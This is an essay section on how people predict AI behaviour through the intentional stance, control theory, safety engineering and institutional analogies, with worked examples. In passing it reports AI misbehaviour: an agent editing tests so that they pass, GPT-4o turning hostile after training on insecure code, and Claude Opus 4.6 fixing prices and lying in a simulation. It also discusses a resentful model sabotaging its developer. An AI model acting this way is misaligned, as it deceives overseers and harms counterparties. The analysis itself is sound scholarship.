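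People can also learn the wrong thing from regular use. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 14 people who had driven a Tesla for a month. They drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention. After the first week, the warnings escalated much less often, because the drivers had learned to respond in time. The institute doubted that they were watching the road any more carefully. They had become better at predicting the warning system because it gave them feedback every few miles. But they could learn very little about when Autopilot would fail from a month of uneventful driving.

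What regular users learn can also go out of date without their knowing. A bicycle that pulled to the left yesterday will do so today, but a manufacturer can change a car's software overnight, and the furniture shop can replace the model behind Martha without changing the name. A customer who has learned over several months that Martha is good at delivery dates and bad at discounts may return to find it good at discounts and bad at delivery dates.

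## When does it help to treat a machine as having goals?

A customer who wants to predict what Martha will do next can ask how a helpful shop assistant would act if the assistant believed that customers had 90 days to return a sofa. A list of the model's billions of weights would not help her. Her question treats the software as a person, which is one of the two errors that intuition invites, but it may be her best way to predict what the software will do.

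The philosopher Daniel Dennett spent much of his career defending this kind of prediction, which he called the intentional stance. Someone who takes it asks what a system would do if it had beliefs and goals and acted on them sensibly. He contrasted it with two other ways of making predictions, the physical stance and the design stance.

### Three stances

People who take the physical stance need to know what a system is made of, what condition it is in and which laws of physics apply. Dennett calls this "the standard laborious method of the physical sciences" (quoted in Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018, *Agents and Devices*). For the design stance, they need to know only what the system is supposed to do, and they assume that it works. Someone who sets an alarm clock for seven expects it to ring at seven, whether it contains springs or a chip. For the intentional stance, they need a guess at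 the system's goals and what information it has, and they assume that it will choose sensibly.

| | Physical stance | Design stance | Intentional stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Work out how far a metal strip bends at 18 degrees and whether it closes the contact | It turns the heating on below 20 degrees, so it will do so now | It wants the room at 20 degrees and believes it is at 18, so it will turn the heating on |
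| Chess program | Follow the voltages in billions of transistors | Read the code and carry out the same search | It wants to win, so it will take the undefended queen |
| AI agent repairing a program | Follow every multiplication on the chips | Learn about its training, instructions and tools, and rule out anything they don't allow | It wants the program to work, so it will run the tests, read the errors and change the code |

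The intentional stance adds little for the thermostat, because the design stance gives the same predictions in about as many words. If a hot lamp under the thermostat leaves the room cold, we can say either that the sensor is too warm or that the thermostat wrongly believes the room is warm. If the contact has corroded, neither description helps, and somebody has to take the physical stance and look at the metal. For a stone, the intentional stance is a hindrance. Someone who supposes that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly.

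The intentional stance saves an enormous amount of work in predicting the chess program. If the program examines ten million positions in a second, a person checking one position a second would need about four months to repeat the search. Working out the best move is much quicker, at least when one move is clearly best. A weak player often can't find that move, since he would have to play as well as the program, but he can still predict that he will lose. The stance fails if the program has a bug that makes it resign when it is winning.

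The intentional stance can work even for a program that doesn't plan ahead. One part of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, plays well by reacting only to the current position. Orseau and colleagues point out that a mechanical description of this part would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while its goal is very simple to state.

It is harder to know which goal to assume for the AI agent. A user may assume that its goal is to make the program work, but an agent whose only goal was to pass the tests would behave the same way until it found that it could edit them. A user who knew that training had rewarded the model for passing tests might have foreseen this by taking the design stance.

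### Agent or device?

It is easy to find a goal for something after watching it, because with hindsight nearly any behaviour serves some purpose. Orseau and colleagues proposed a test that makes explanations by goals compete with simpler ones. They left out the design stance and compared two kinds of hypothesis. A device follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent pursues a goal, with occasional mistakes. If the two are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

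P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner passes eight junctions and turns left or right at each. If it is an agent, it is heading for one of four rooms, all equally likely, and takes the shortest way at 90% of junctions. If it is a device, it has a rule of always turning left or a rule of always turning right, also equally likely, and it follows its rule 90% of the time. We see it take the shortest way to the kitchen at every junction, with five left turns and three right turns. Ignoring the small chance that it was heading for another room and kept making mistakes, the two probabilities are

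agent: ¼ × 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.108

device: ½ × (0.9⁵ × 0.1³ + 0.9³ × 0.1⁵) ≈ 0.0003.

The probability that the cleaner is an agent is therefore about 99.7%. Now suppose the shortest way to the kitchen is eight left turns. The agent hypothesis still gives 0.108, but the device hypothesis gives about 0.215, so the probability that the cleaner is an agent falls to one third. The cleaner has gone just as directly to the kitchen, but "always turn left" was more likely beforehand than "heading for the kitchen".

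In the experiments, a yellow triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. A device's next move could depend on its last move and on what was in front of it, which allows 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, rules. The odds below follow from the published scores.

| Path of the triangle | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | about 940 to 1 |
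| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | more than 250 million to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | about 12 to 1 |

Neither hypothesis predicted the random moves well. On another path, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned away to the green one. The odds favored the agent hypothesis by about 700 trillion to 1 when the researchers allowed agents to change goals, but favored the device hypothesis by about a trillion to 1 when they didn't. The path was the same, so the result depended on which explanations the observer had considered. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the result a subjective probability.

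The test can show that a goal predicts the triangle's path, but not that the triangle has a goal, because an experimenter could be choosing its moves. The test also becomes much harder outside a small grid, since nobody could list every goal that an AI agent might pursue in a company's computer network.

### Would it have acted differently?

If we judge a system only by what it does, we may mistake luck for purpose. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) imagine a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but that would not have been bigger if the pipe had been wider. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

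In a simple example, a mouse is in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right nine times in ten and otherwise on the left. The mouse chooses a direction, but the ground is icy and one time in four it slips the opposite way. If it aims right, it gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and if it aims left, 30%. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times in four, aiming left gives it the 70% chance instead. A mouse that learns about the ice and starts aiming left is choosing its direction to get the cheese, while one that keeps aiming right may just have a habit of turning right.

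A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by trial and error with rewards. The finished policy, the rule the system follows after training, won't adapt, but training in a changed world would have produced a different policy. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

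A language model's weights are also frozen, but a user can tell it when the effects of its actions have changed. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to free some disk space and tells it that the delete command now only moves files to an archive on the same disk. If the agent looks for another way to free space, it has adapted without retraining. So an AI agent may pass the test on its own, whereas a thermostat passes only together with its designers.

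The variables the investigator includes can determine whether the method finds an agent. Kenton and colleagues also admit that their procedure wrongly counts a person and a robot as a single agent when they share one goal. The method therefore can't always identify which part of a larger system has the goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively. They ask whether a mouse that runs to the cheese wants that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter could test this by swapping the cheese for olives, but each answer allows a more detailed question. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) likewise holds that we can usually interpret a system as an agent in many ways,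 and questions whether we can tell agents from non-agents even in principle.

This is less of a problem for someone who has a particular decision to make. The user whose agent repairs programs only needs to know whether it would rather fix the code or edit the tests, not all of its goals. He can find out by letting it do either.

Failure is harder to interpret than success, because an agent that doesn't reach a goal may be unable to reach it or may not be trying. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes to separate these explanations by first testing whether a model can do each part of a task, then checking whether it uses those abilities on the whole task.

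### Predicting the character

A language model can sound like a patient teacher in one conversation and a jealous lover in the next, so it is hard to say what goals the model itself has. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggests that we think of the model as playing a character and predict what that character would do. The paper is mainly about base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't had the further training that turns them into commercial assistants. If the text begins as a conversation with a helpful assistant, the model continues it as such an assistant would. If the user turns the conversation into a love triangle, the model is likely to play a rejected lover, because such characters are common in its training text.

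Unlike an actor with a script, the model doesn't start with a complete character. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to a player in a game of twenty questions who never thinks of an object and only gives answers consistent with the earlier ones. When the user gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. If the user makes it answer again, it may name a different object, whereas a person who had been thinking of a teapot would say "teapot" both times.

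This account also helps people distinguish kinds of falsehood without deciding whether the model believes anything. If a model gives many different answers to the same question, it is making them up. If it always says that France are the football world champions because its training text ended before Argentina won in 2022, it is playing an honest person who is out of date. A deceptive character may also be consistent, but it has to adapt its lies to what each listener knows. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a car dealer who lies to one buyer about a car's age and to another about its mileage. An investigator could expose the dealer by posing as each buyer in turn.

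They were unsure how well the idea would apply to models after further training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who all work at Anthropic, argue that it still applies. They propose that a model first learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give the response it contains.

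This would explain why GPT-4o became hostile after training on insecure code. A programmer who puts security holes in software without being asked may well be malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. If the user in each training example asks for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and experiments have found that a model trained this way doesn't become hostile in general. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. In another experiment, training a model to use archaic names for birds also led it to say that the United States has 38 states, the number it had in the 1880s.

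Some evidence comes from inside the models. Anthropic's *persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. Marks and colleagues report that one such pattern, which drives the hostility in GPT-4o, is also active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) measures how often models show a trait, such as flattery, in the subjects they were trained on and in new ones. On a suitable scale, the two rates follow a straight line across several model families, so the first can be used to estimate the second.

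Some of a model's mistakes don't look like mistakes any character would make. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues think the model was trying to portray the Assistant and failing, like an actor given contradictory stage directions. That may be right, but their theory is hard to refute if human-like behaviour counts in its favour and any other behaviour counts as bad acting. They do say that text serving some purpose other than portraying the Assistant, such as a hidden message, would count against it. An observer might find it hard to tell such text from an ordinary mistake.

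The role-play account also leaves open whether all of a model's goals belong to the Assistant. In a simulation where it had to run a business for maximum profit, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. To predict this correctly, someone would have had to expect a ruthless trader rather than an honest assistant. The account helps with prediction only if people can tell in advance which character they will get.

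### Objections to talk of goals

Some critics think people shouldn't describe machines as having goals at all. Venkatesh Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, argues that words like "intentionality" and "general intelligence" are too ill-defined to support predictions about AI. He jokes that a printed bus schedule "thinks" 1,000 moves ahead and is "smarter" than anyone who can't memorise it. In his view, engineers can align a car's wheels with its steering, but it is nonsense to talk about aligning an AI's intentions with ours.

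The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suspects that people who find "reasoning" in language models are misreading systems that only model which words are likely to come next. She also discusses ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. If a user typed "You hate me", ELIZA could reply "What makes you think I hate you?" by swapping pronouns and adding a stock phrase.

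Dennett's answer to examples like the bus schedule was that treating something as having beliefs and goals is justified only if it lets us predict more than we could otherwise. He imagined someone claiming that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern does stay there, but everyone already knew it would. A bus schedule fails the test because reading it gives every prediction anyone could want. ELIZA fails for anyone who has its rules. A chess program passes, and so does an AI agent if its user can foresee its next steps by asking what it is trying to do. This doesn't refute Bender, who is asking what the system really does, not which description is useful.

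Dennett's criterion doesn't help if people choose the goal after seeing what the machine did. A user who decides that his agent wanted to please him when it fixes the code, and that it wanted to save effort when it edits the tests, can explain any result this way but can't predict the next one. He has to name the goal before he sees the result, and his prediction has to beat one from a simpler description, as in Orseau and colleagues' test. Even then, two goals that have led to the same behaviour so far may lead to different behaviour later. Whether it helps to assume a goal also depends on who is predicting. An engineer who has ELIZA's rules gains nothing from the intentional stance, while a user who has never seen them might gain a little.

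Another objection, which the criterion doesn't answer, is about responsibility. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, warns that the phrase "AI makes a decision" hides the people who chose the data, set the thresholds and used the result. It recommends that laws describe systems with verbs such as "score" and "rank", and keep "decide" for people and institutions. A law should name the contractor that uses a face-matching program and the developer that trained it, rather than say that AI verifies identity.

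It seems right that a company that tells an agent to maximise profits should be legally responsible for the result, however well the agent's supposed goals predict its behaviour. But a supplier about to negotiate with that agent needs to know that it may lie to get a lower price, and he would learn very little from hearing that it scores and ranks possible replies. People can treat the agent as having goals when they predict its behaviour and still blame the company for what it does.

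The risk of false trust is harder to avoid. Brookings warns that human names, voices and displays of emotion can lead people to tell a system too much or rely on it too heavily. Successful predictions may make this worse. A customer who finds that Martha usually behaves like a helpful assistant may then assume that it is loyal to her, or that it would admit when it doesn't know something. She learns little from her ordinary requests about the unusual one where the comparison with a person fails, just as a driver learns little from a month of uneventful driving about the unusual situation where Autopilot fails.

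### Goals without consciousness

The intentional stance doesn't require a system to feel anything. People predict that a company will raise its prices because it wants more profit, without supposing that it enjoys the money. But people can easily go from attributing goals to attributing feelings. When people read that the fictional assistant Corion was autonomous, they credited it with a capacity for pain.

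Shanahan and colleagues write that there is "no-one at home" in a model that talks about its own survival. They also think such a model could do at least as much harm as a person under serious threat if it had access to email or a bank account. Someone who lost money to the model would lose just as much even if it was only playing a part.

Rao argues that any special fear of AI makes sense only if there is "something it is like" to be the AI, a phrase for conscious experience that the philosopher Thomas Nagel made famous. He accepts that AI has ordinary engineering risks, as bridges do. An agent that empties a bank account could be one of these, and the engineer who has to stop it will still want to know what it is likely to try next. The engineer can ask that without knowing whether the agent is conscious.

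Marks and colleagues recommend generally treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does. Part of their reason is that a model that portrays the Assistant as mistreated may also portray it as resentful, and a resentful character might sabotage its developer's work. They consider it plausible but highly uncertain that AI systems have conscious experiences, and this argument doesn't depend on whether they do.

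Being able to predict what a machine will do doesn't settle whether it is conscious. Readers can often tell what a character in a novel will do next without concluding that the character is conscious. Parents often can't tell why a baby has started crying, but they don't doubt that it is upset.

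## What do models drawn from control and organisations add?

When an AI agent goes wrong, people look for a broken part if they think of it as an object, or a motive if they think of it as a person. Two other kinds of model don't depend on finding a broken part or a motive. Control engineers study what keeps a system within acceptable limits and how it gets outside them. Social scientists compare AI to markets, states and companies, which process information without being physical objects or having minds like ours.

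### Sixteen disturbances and four responses

Ashby, who defined machines by how they behave, also found a limit on what any controller can achieve. He called it the law of requisite variety, where variety is the number of different things that can happen. Suppose a heater has to keep a hut at a steady temperature while the temperature outside varies in whole degrees from 1 to 16. The heater has four settings, which add 0, 4, 8 or 12 degrees. If it adds 12 when the outside temperature is 1 to 4, 8 when it is 5 to 8, and so on, the hut will always be at 13, 14, 15 or 16 degrees.

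No other way of using the four settings would leave fewer than four inside temperatures. On any one setting, each outside temperature produces a different inside temperature, so a given inside temperature can come about in at most four ways, one for each setting. Sixteen outside temperatures therefore produce at least 16/4 = 4 inside ones. The calculation is simpler in bits, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice. Sixteen disturbances are 4 bits and four responses are 2 bits, which leaves at least 4 − 2 = 2 bits, or four outcomes.

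The law assumes that, for any one response, different disturbances give different outcomes. People often leave out this condition and say that a controller must have at least as much variety as whatever disturbs it. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains that this is not true in general, because a system can absorb some disturbances before the controller acts. If the hut's walls were so thick that each pair of neighbouring outside temperatures had the same effect indoors, there would be only eight disturbances, and four settings could reduce them to two outcomes. A bacterium has only two actions, moving about at random more often or less often, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

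The law also concerns only the number of outcomes, not whether they are good. A heater that added 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees could also reduce the sixteen temperatures to four, but they would be 4, 8, 12 and 16 degrees.

An off switch gives a manager only two responses to a program, on and off. Switching off still deals with every kind of misbehaviour because, once the program is off, no work gets done whatever the disturbance. A manager who wants the work to continue needs a separate response for each kind of mistake that calls for one. Ashby applied the same reasoning to dictators, and wrote that Hitler's supposedly total control over Germany amounted to one man-power. By this measure, the far greater combined capacity of thousands of officials belonged to them rather than to him.

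### What a good regulator has to know

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant later set out to prove a bolder claim, that modelling is a necessary part of control. Their theorem proves much less than people still cite it to show, which is that anything that controls its surroundings well, such as a brain or an AI system, must contain a model of them.

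In the theorem, the system is in some state s, the regulator chooses a response r, and the two together fix the outcome. A regulator is good if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, which Conant and Ashby measured by entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is zero if the same thing always happens. The theorem says that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible entropy always responds to the same state in the same way, so that r = h(s) for some fixed rule h.

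The proof is short. Suppose that in a certain kind of weather a heater chooses between two settings by tossing a coin. If the settings lead to different temperatures, the heater is not the best possible, because it could make the room more predictable by always choosing the setting that leads to the more common temperature. If they lead to the same temperature, a simpler heater would do as well without the coin. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* works through an example with three equally likely states, in which a coin toss in one state gives the wrong outcome one time in six overall. The entropy of the outcome is about 0.65 bits, and dropping the coin toss reduces it to zero.

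The "model" in the title is therefore only a fixed rule that links responses to states. If one setting suits every kind of weather, a heater stuck on that setting is a good regulator, though nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. A thermostat that always heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit is also a good regulator, because the theorem's measure of success is entropy, which depends only on how steady the outcome is. Both kinds of example come from the explanation, which also includes the theorem's assumption that the regulator has perfect information about the system.

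Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some regulators that are not models succeed equally well, but called them "unnecessarily complex". They also wrote that their result changed model-making "from optional to compulsory" and gave brain science a theoretical foundation. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth calls their claim "simply false" if making a model has its usual meaning of working out a system's variables or structure from information about it. A good regulator behaves as if it first worked out the system's state and then chose a response, but it need not go through those steps internally. A commenter on Wentworth's piece complains that people have used the theorem to make sweeping claims about how to organise society or build an ethical superintelligence.

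In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove something closer to the popular version. They call a system a good regulator if it can start within a set of acceptable conditions, such as a room temperature between 19 and 25 degrees, and stay within it. An observer can always interpret such a system's internal states as beliefs about its surroundings that change consistently as new information arrives. But the beliefs are part of the observer's description, much as in Dennett's intentional stance, and they may be trivial. The observer could credit the stuck heater with a single, unchanging belief that the weather is of a kind it can cope with.

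Someone who supervises an AI agent can't tell from good results how well the agent models its task. An agent that has kept a warehouse well stocked for a year may have a detailed model of what the warehouse needs, or it may follow a simple rule that happened to suit that year.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson's approach to safety is the most practical of the control models, and it doesn't depend on either theorem. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she argued that engineers usually explain an accident as a chain of events that starts when a component fails. This is the assumption of failure by damage, extended to include operators' mistakes. It suits accidents caused by a burst pipe or a snapped cable, but misses those in which every part works as designed and the parts together cause harm.

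One of Leveson's examples is a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of both a catalyst and the cooling water. The programmers were told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should leave its settings alone and sound an alarm. One day the computer had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and left its settings alone, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Leveson says the components also worked as specified in the losses of the Ariane 5 rocket and the Mars Polar Lander.

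Adding spare parts doesn't prevent such accidents and can even cause trouble. When NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem came from the extra system that managed the two versions.

In the current form of Leveson's model, set out in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), a controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on a process. The controller relies on a picture of the process's present state, which it updates from feedback. Safety means keeping the process within constraints, such as a maximum pressure, and an accident happens when the controls fail to do so. In the English reactor, nothing enforced the constraint that catalyst must never go in without enough cooling water. Investigators should ask why the constraint was missing, who was supposed to enforce it and what feedback they had, then ask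 the same questions about the managers and regulators above them.

Leveson also separates preventing accidents from assigning blame. In 1995 an American Airlines crew approaching Cali, in Colombia, wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo, labelled R on their chart. The pilot typed R into the flight-management system, which selected the Romeo beacon near Bogotá and turned the plane towards mountainous terrain, where it crashed. Leveson lists seven explanations for why typing R went wrong, including the pilot's failure to check the new course, the airline's training, the mismatch between chart and computer, and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Each explains the events completely, so an investigator's choice of one may reveal more about the investigator than about the crash.

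A fair objection to the control model is that it can explain any accident afterwards. If harm occurred, some control must have been inadequate, just as any behaviour serves some goal in hindsight. The model is useful only if engineers can use it to find the missing constraint before the accident. Leveson observes that accidents usually follow a change in the system or its surroundings, so engineers at least know when to look.

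### AI as an institution

The second family of models comes from the study of organisations. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that it is a mistake to think of large AI models primarily as intelligent agents. They compare these systems to writing, printing and other inventions that let people use what others have learned, and to markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number. An official form reduces a person's circumstances to a few categories. A language model condenses an enormous amount of text into its weights and gives users some of it back, rearranged. All three leave information out, so it makes sense to ask what a language model omits, who gains from it and which institutions could correct its errors.

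The political theorist David Runciman argued in *The Handover* (2023) that people began building powerful artificial agents several centuries ago, in the form of states and corporations. These can keep promises for longer than any person lives and do things no individual could. They have made people richer and safer, but they can also do enormous harm, and they have no conscience of their own. He thinks an important question about AI is how it will change states and corporations, and whether they will still need people as much.

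Farrell and his colleagues use the comparison with institutions as a reason to stop regarding models as agents. But Runciman considers institutions to be artificial agents themselves, so on his view, AI's resemblance to a corporation doesn't show that it lacks goals.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but over decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be limited in the same way by how fast organisations can change, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also think people can keep control of AI with much the same methods a control engineer would recommend, such as audits, automatic cut-outs and giving a program access only to what it needs.

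Speed is an obvious objection to all these comparisons. Munger (2024), in *The Whirlpool of the Artificial*, contrasts the modern state, in which officials invented the categories and worked at human pace, with systems that derive their categories from data. He thinks elections are too slow to correct such systems. The objection only partly applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which concerns how quickly people adopt AI, because a fast system may still spread slowly. A firm may take five years to decide to let agents buy its supplies, but after that they can place a thousand wrong orders in a morning.

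Institutions are also hard to copy. A company that hires a hundred buyers gets people with different habits, one of whom may notice that an order looks odd, whereas a hundred instances of one model are likely to miss the same things.

The lack of human members may matter most. As a work-to-rule shows, organisations rely on people who ignore a foolish rule when it would do damage. Officials can also refuse an order, tell a journalist about it or go to prison for obeying it, and AI agents have no comparable reasons to hold back. Slee (2023), in *What Kind of Thing is Artificial Intelligence?*, suggests that human members count for less than this, because a corporation acts through them much as an ant colony acts through its ants, and no single ant decides what the colony does. But ants don't blow the whistle, and employees sometimes do. (Slee's essay is a set of unfinished notes, and he offers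 the comparison only as a suggestion.)

### The duplicate orders

A hypothetical case shows how the models differ. A manufacturer has 40 AI agents that buy parts for its factories. On Friday night it installs an update that replaces the AI model the agents run on, rewords their instructions, changes the ordering software and gives each agent a new list of parts to look after. On Monday the factories need 100 kinds of part, and the agents order 20 of them twice.

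A manager who uses the object model assumes that something broke during the update. If one server received a damaged copy, for example, the duplicates should come from the agents on that server, whatever they were buying. The manager blames whoever installed the update and has it installed again.

With the goal model, he asks what the agents are trying to do. The new instructions may require that production never stop, in which case an agent that orders twice is being careful. Most of the duplicates should then be parts that the factories can't run without. If someone blocks second orders to the same supplier, the agents will probably try another. Whoever wrote the instructions is responsible, and the repair is to rewrite them so that surplus stock also counts as a failure.

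Using the control model, he looks for missing feedback. Suppose the new software records an order only when the supplier confirms it, which can take hours. An agent that checks the stock every hour sees a shortage and no order, so it orders again. Players of the beer game similarly forgot beer that was already on its way, although they could have kept track of it. If missing feedback is the cause, duplicates should follow slow confirmations, for cheap screws as much as for vital motors, and blocking second orders should stop them. The people responsible are those who changed the feedback without finding out what depended on it, and those who approved the change. The firm should show the agents every unconfirmed order. Refusing all second orders would be a poor substitute for this, because a factory sometimes needs more.

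Using the organisation model, he examines how the work is divided. If the new lists gave some parts to two agents, each may have placed one sensible order. The duplicate orders should then come from pairs of agents, and no agent's own records will show a mistake. The managers who drew up the lists are responsible, and they should put one agent in charge of each part or keep a shared register of orders.

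| Model | Where the duplicates should be | Who is responsible | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | On one server, for any part | Whoever installed the update | Reinstall it or restore the old version |
| Goal | Among parts the factories can't run without | Whoever wrote the instructions | Make surplus stock count as a failure |
| Control | Where suppliers are slow to confirm | Whoever changed the feedback or approved the change | Show agents their unconfirmed orders |
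| Organisation | Among parts on two agents' lists | The managers who divided the work | Put one agent in charge of each part |

Restoring the old version would probably stop the duplicates in all four cases, because the update changed everything at once. A manager who did this might conclude that the update had been damaged, and the firm would have the same trouble the next time it changed its ordering software. More than one model could also be right, since an agent with both anxious instructions and slow feedback is more likely to place a duplicate order than an agent with only one of these problems.

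The parts suppliers will bill the firm in any case, so the models are mainly useful for deciding which people in the firm, or which of its software vendors, should have prevented the mistake.

### How analogies affect regulation

Lawmakers also choose between models, usually analogies. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 of them in LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a review of how people describe AI and what each description emphasises to policymakers. He groups the analogies by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what its side effects are. The list includes analogies similar to all the models used on the duplicate orders.

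A legislator who regards AI as a product will think of product safety rules, which may miss risks that arise while a company is still developing a system. One who regards it as an agent will naturally ask how it responds to incentives and whether it serves the person it works for. Comparing AI to complex adaptive systems draws attention to accidents that no single part causes. Another comparison groups AI with markets, bureaucracies and democracies as an "intelligence technology", which raises questions of bias and control.

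American courts have already had to choose a comparison for search engines. In censorship cases in the mid-2000s, judges treated them rather like newspapers that decide what to print. A similar choice could affect chatbots, because American law protects online services from liability for content that their users provide. A chatbot's maker may have some of this protection if the chatbot is like a search engine, but may have none if it produces its own content. In lawsuits over image generators, artists have described the programs as collage tools that contain compressed copies of their pictures. Defenders of the programs have compared them to an inspector who measures every picture and keeps none, which would suggest that training them doesn't infringe copyright.

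These cases show that lawyers argue about analogies, but not how often an analogy changes the result. Judges may choose the analogy that supports a decision they already favour. LawAI's review also reports a 2011 experiment on a different subject, in which people read descriptions of crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read about a beast were more inclined to recommend tougher policing, while those who read about a virus gave more weight to policies like those used in public health. The metaphor changed the size of the majority, but most people in both groups still preferred law and order.

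An analogy can do more lasting harm once lawmakers write it into a definition. American export controls in the 1990s defined a "high-performance computer" by fixed thresholds, even though the technology was changing fast.

In a review, Maas advises against looking for one correct metaphor and says that in some sense a metaphor can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is reasonable if the purpose is to get a committee's attention, but if someone uses an analogy to predict what a system will do, the prediction can be wrong.

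### Which model predicts best?

The manufacturer could compare its models by recording each one's forecast before Tuesday's orders go out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agents duplicate 20 of Tuesday's 100 orders. They duplicate 18 of the 25 orders to slow suppliers and 5 of the 25 orders for vital parts. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability it gave for each order and what happened (1 for a duplicate, 0 otherwise), then average the squares over all the orders. Lower scores are better.

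| Forecast | Chance of a duplicate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No model, only Monday's rate | 20% for every order | 0.16 |
| Control | 70% for slow suppliers, 5% for the rest | 0.07 |
| Goal | 70% for vital parts, 5% for the rest | 0.24 |

Here the control model does much better than Monday's rate, and the goal model does worse than no model. With other records, the order might be reversed. The firm could then check the cause by changing one thing at a time, for example showing half the agents their unconfirmed orders and giving the other half new instructions.

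One firm's duplicates would show only which model suited that fault. A general comparison would need many faults of different kinds, with forecasts made before anyone knew the causes. It would also have to allow for the forecasters' skill, because none of these models produces predictions on its own. Two managers who both use the goal model may assume different goals, and an expert in control may do well with any model. Researchers could deal with this by assigning the models to people at random and giving everyone the same records.

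Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind that compares all four models on AI agents. Orseau and colleagues compared explanations based on goals with ones based on simple rules, but only for triangles on a small grid, and they included no model of control or organisation. Leveson writes that scientific comparisons between her methods and older ones are just beginning. These test how well engineers find hazards in a design, which is close to prediction, but they compare her methods only with other engineering methods, not with the models of AI that lawyers and politicians use.

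## How can intuitions be retrained, and how fast?

A manager can learn in an afternoon to look for missing feedback when his ordering agents go wrong, but his first thought may still be that something has broken. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wanted people who work with computers to get rid of such first thoughts. In his 1988 essay *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, he argued that students should learn programming as though they had no earlier experience of machines.

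### Starting with a blank mind

Dijkstra argued that people usually cope with novelty by comparing the new thing with a familiar one and stretching the old words a little. He thought this works while change is gradual, but that after a sharp break past experience is no longer relevant and the comparisons mislead. He considered computers such a break, partly because tiny changes to a program can have drastic effects and partly because of the range of scales involved. A computation may take a microsecond or half an hour, a ratio of more than a billion, and the programmer has to deal with the whole range using one technology, whereas a town planner doesn't have to deal with individual bricks. Dijkstra concluded that people must approach computing with a blank mind, as they would a foreign language that nobody can translate into their own.

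He saw the old comparisons everywhere in the software industry. People spoke of "maintaining" programs, as if they wore out. He described an oil company that believed its Pascal programs didn't last as long as its Fortran ones because nobody maintained Pascal. He wanted programmers to say "error" instead of "bug", since a bug sounds like something that crept in while nobody was looking. He also suggested fines for talking about programs as if they were people: a quarter for undergraduates, two quarters for graduate students and five dollars for professors.

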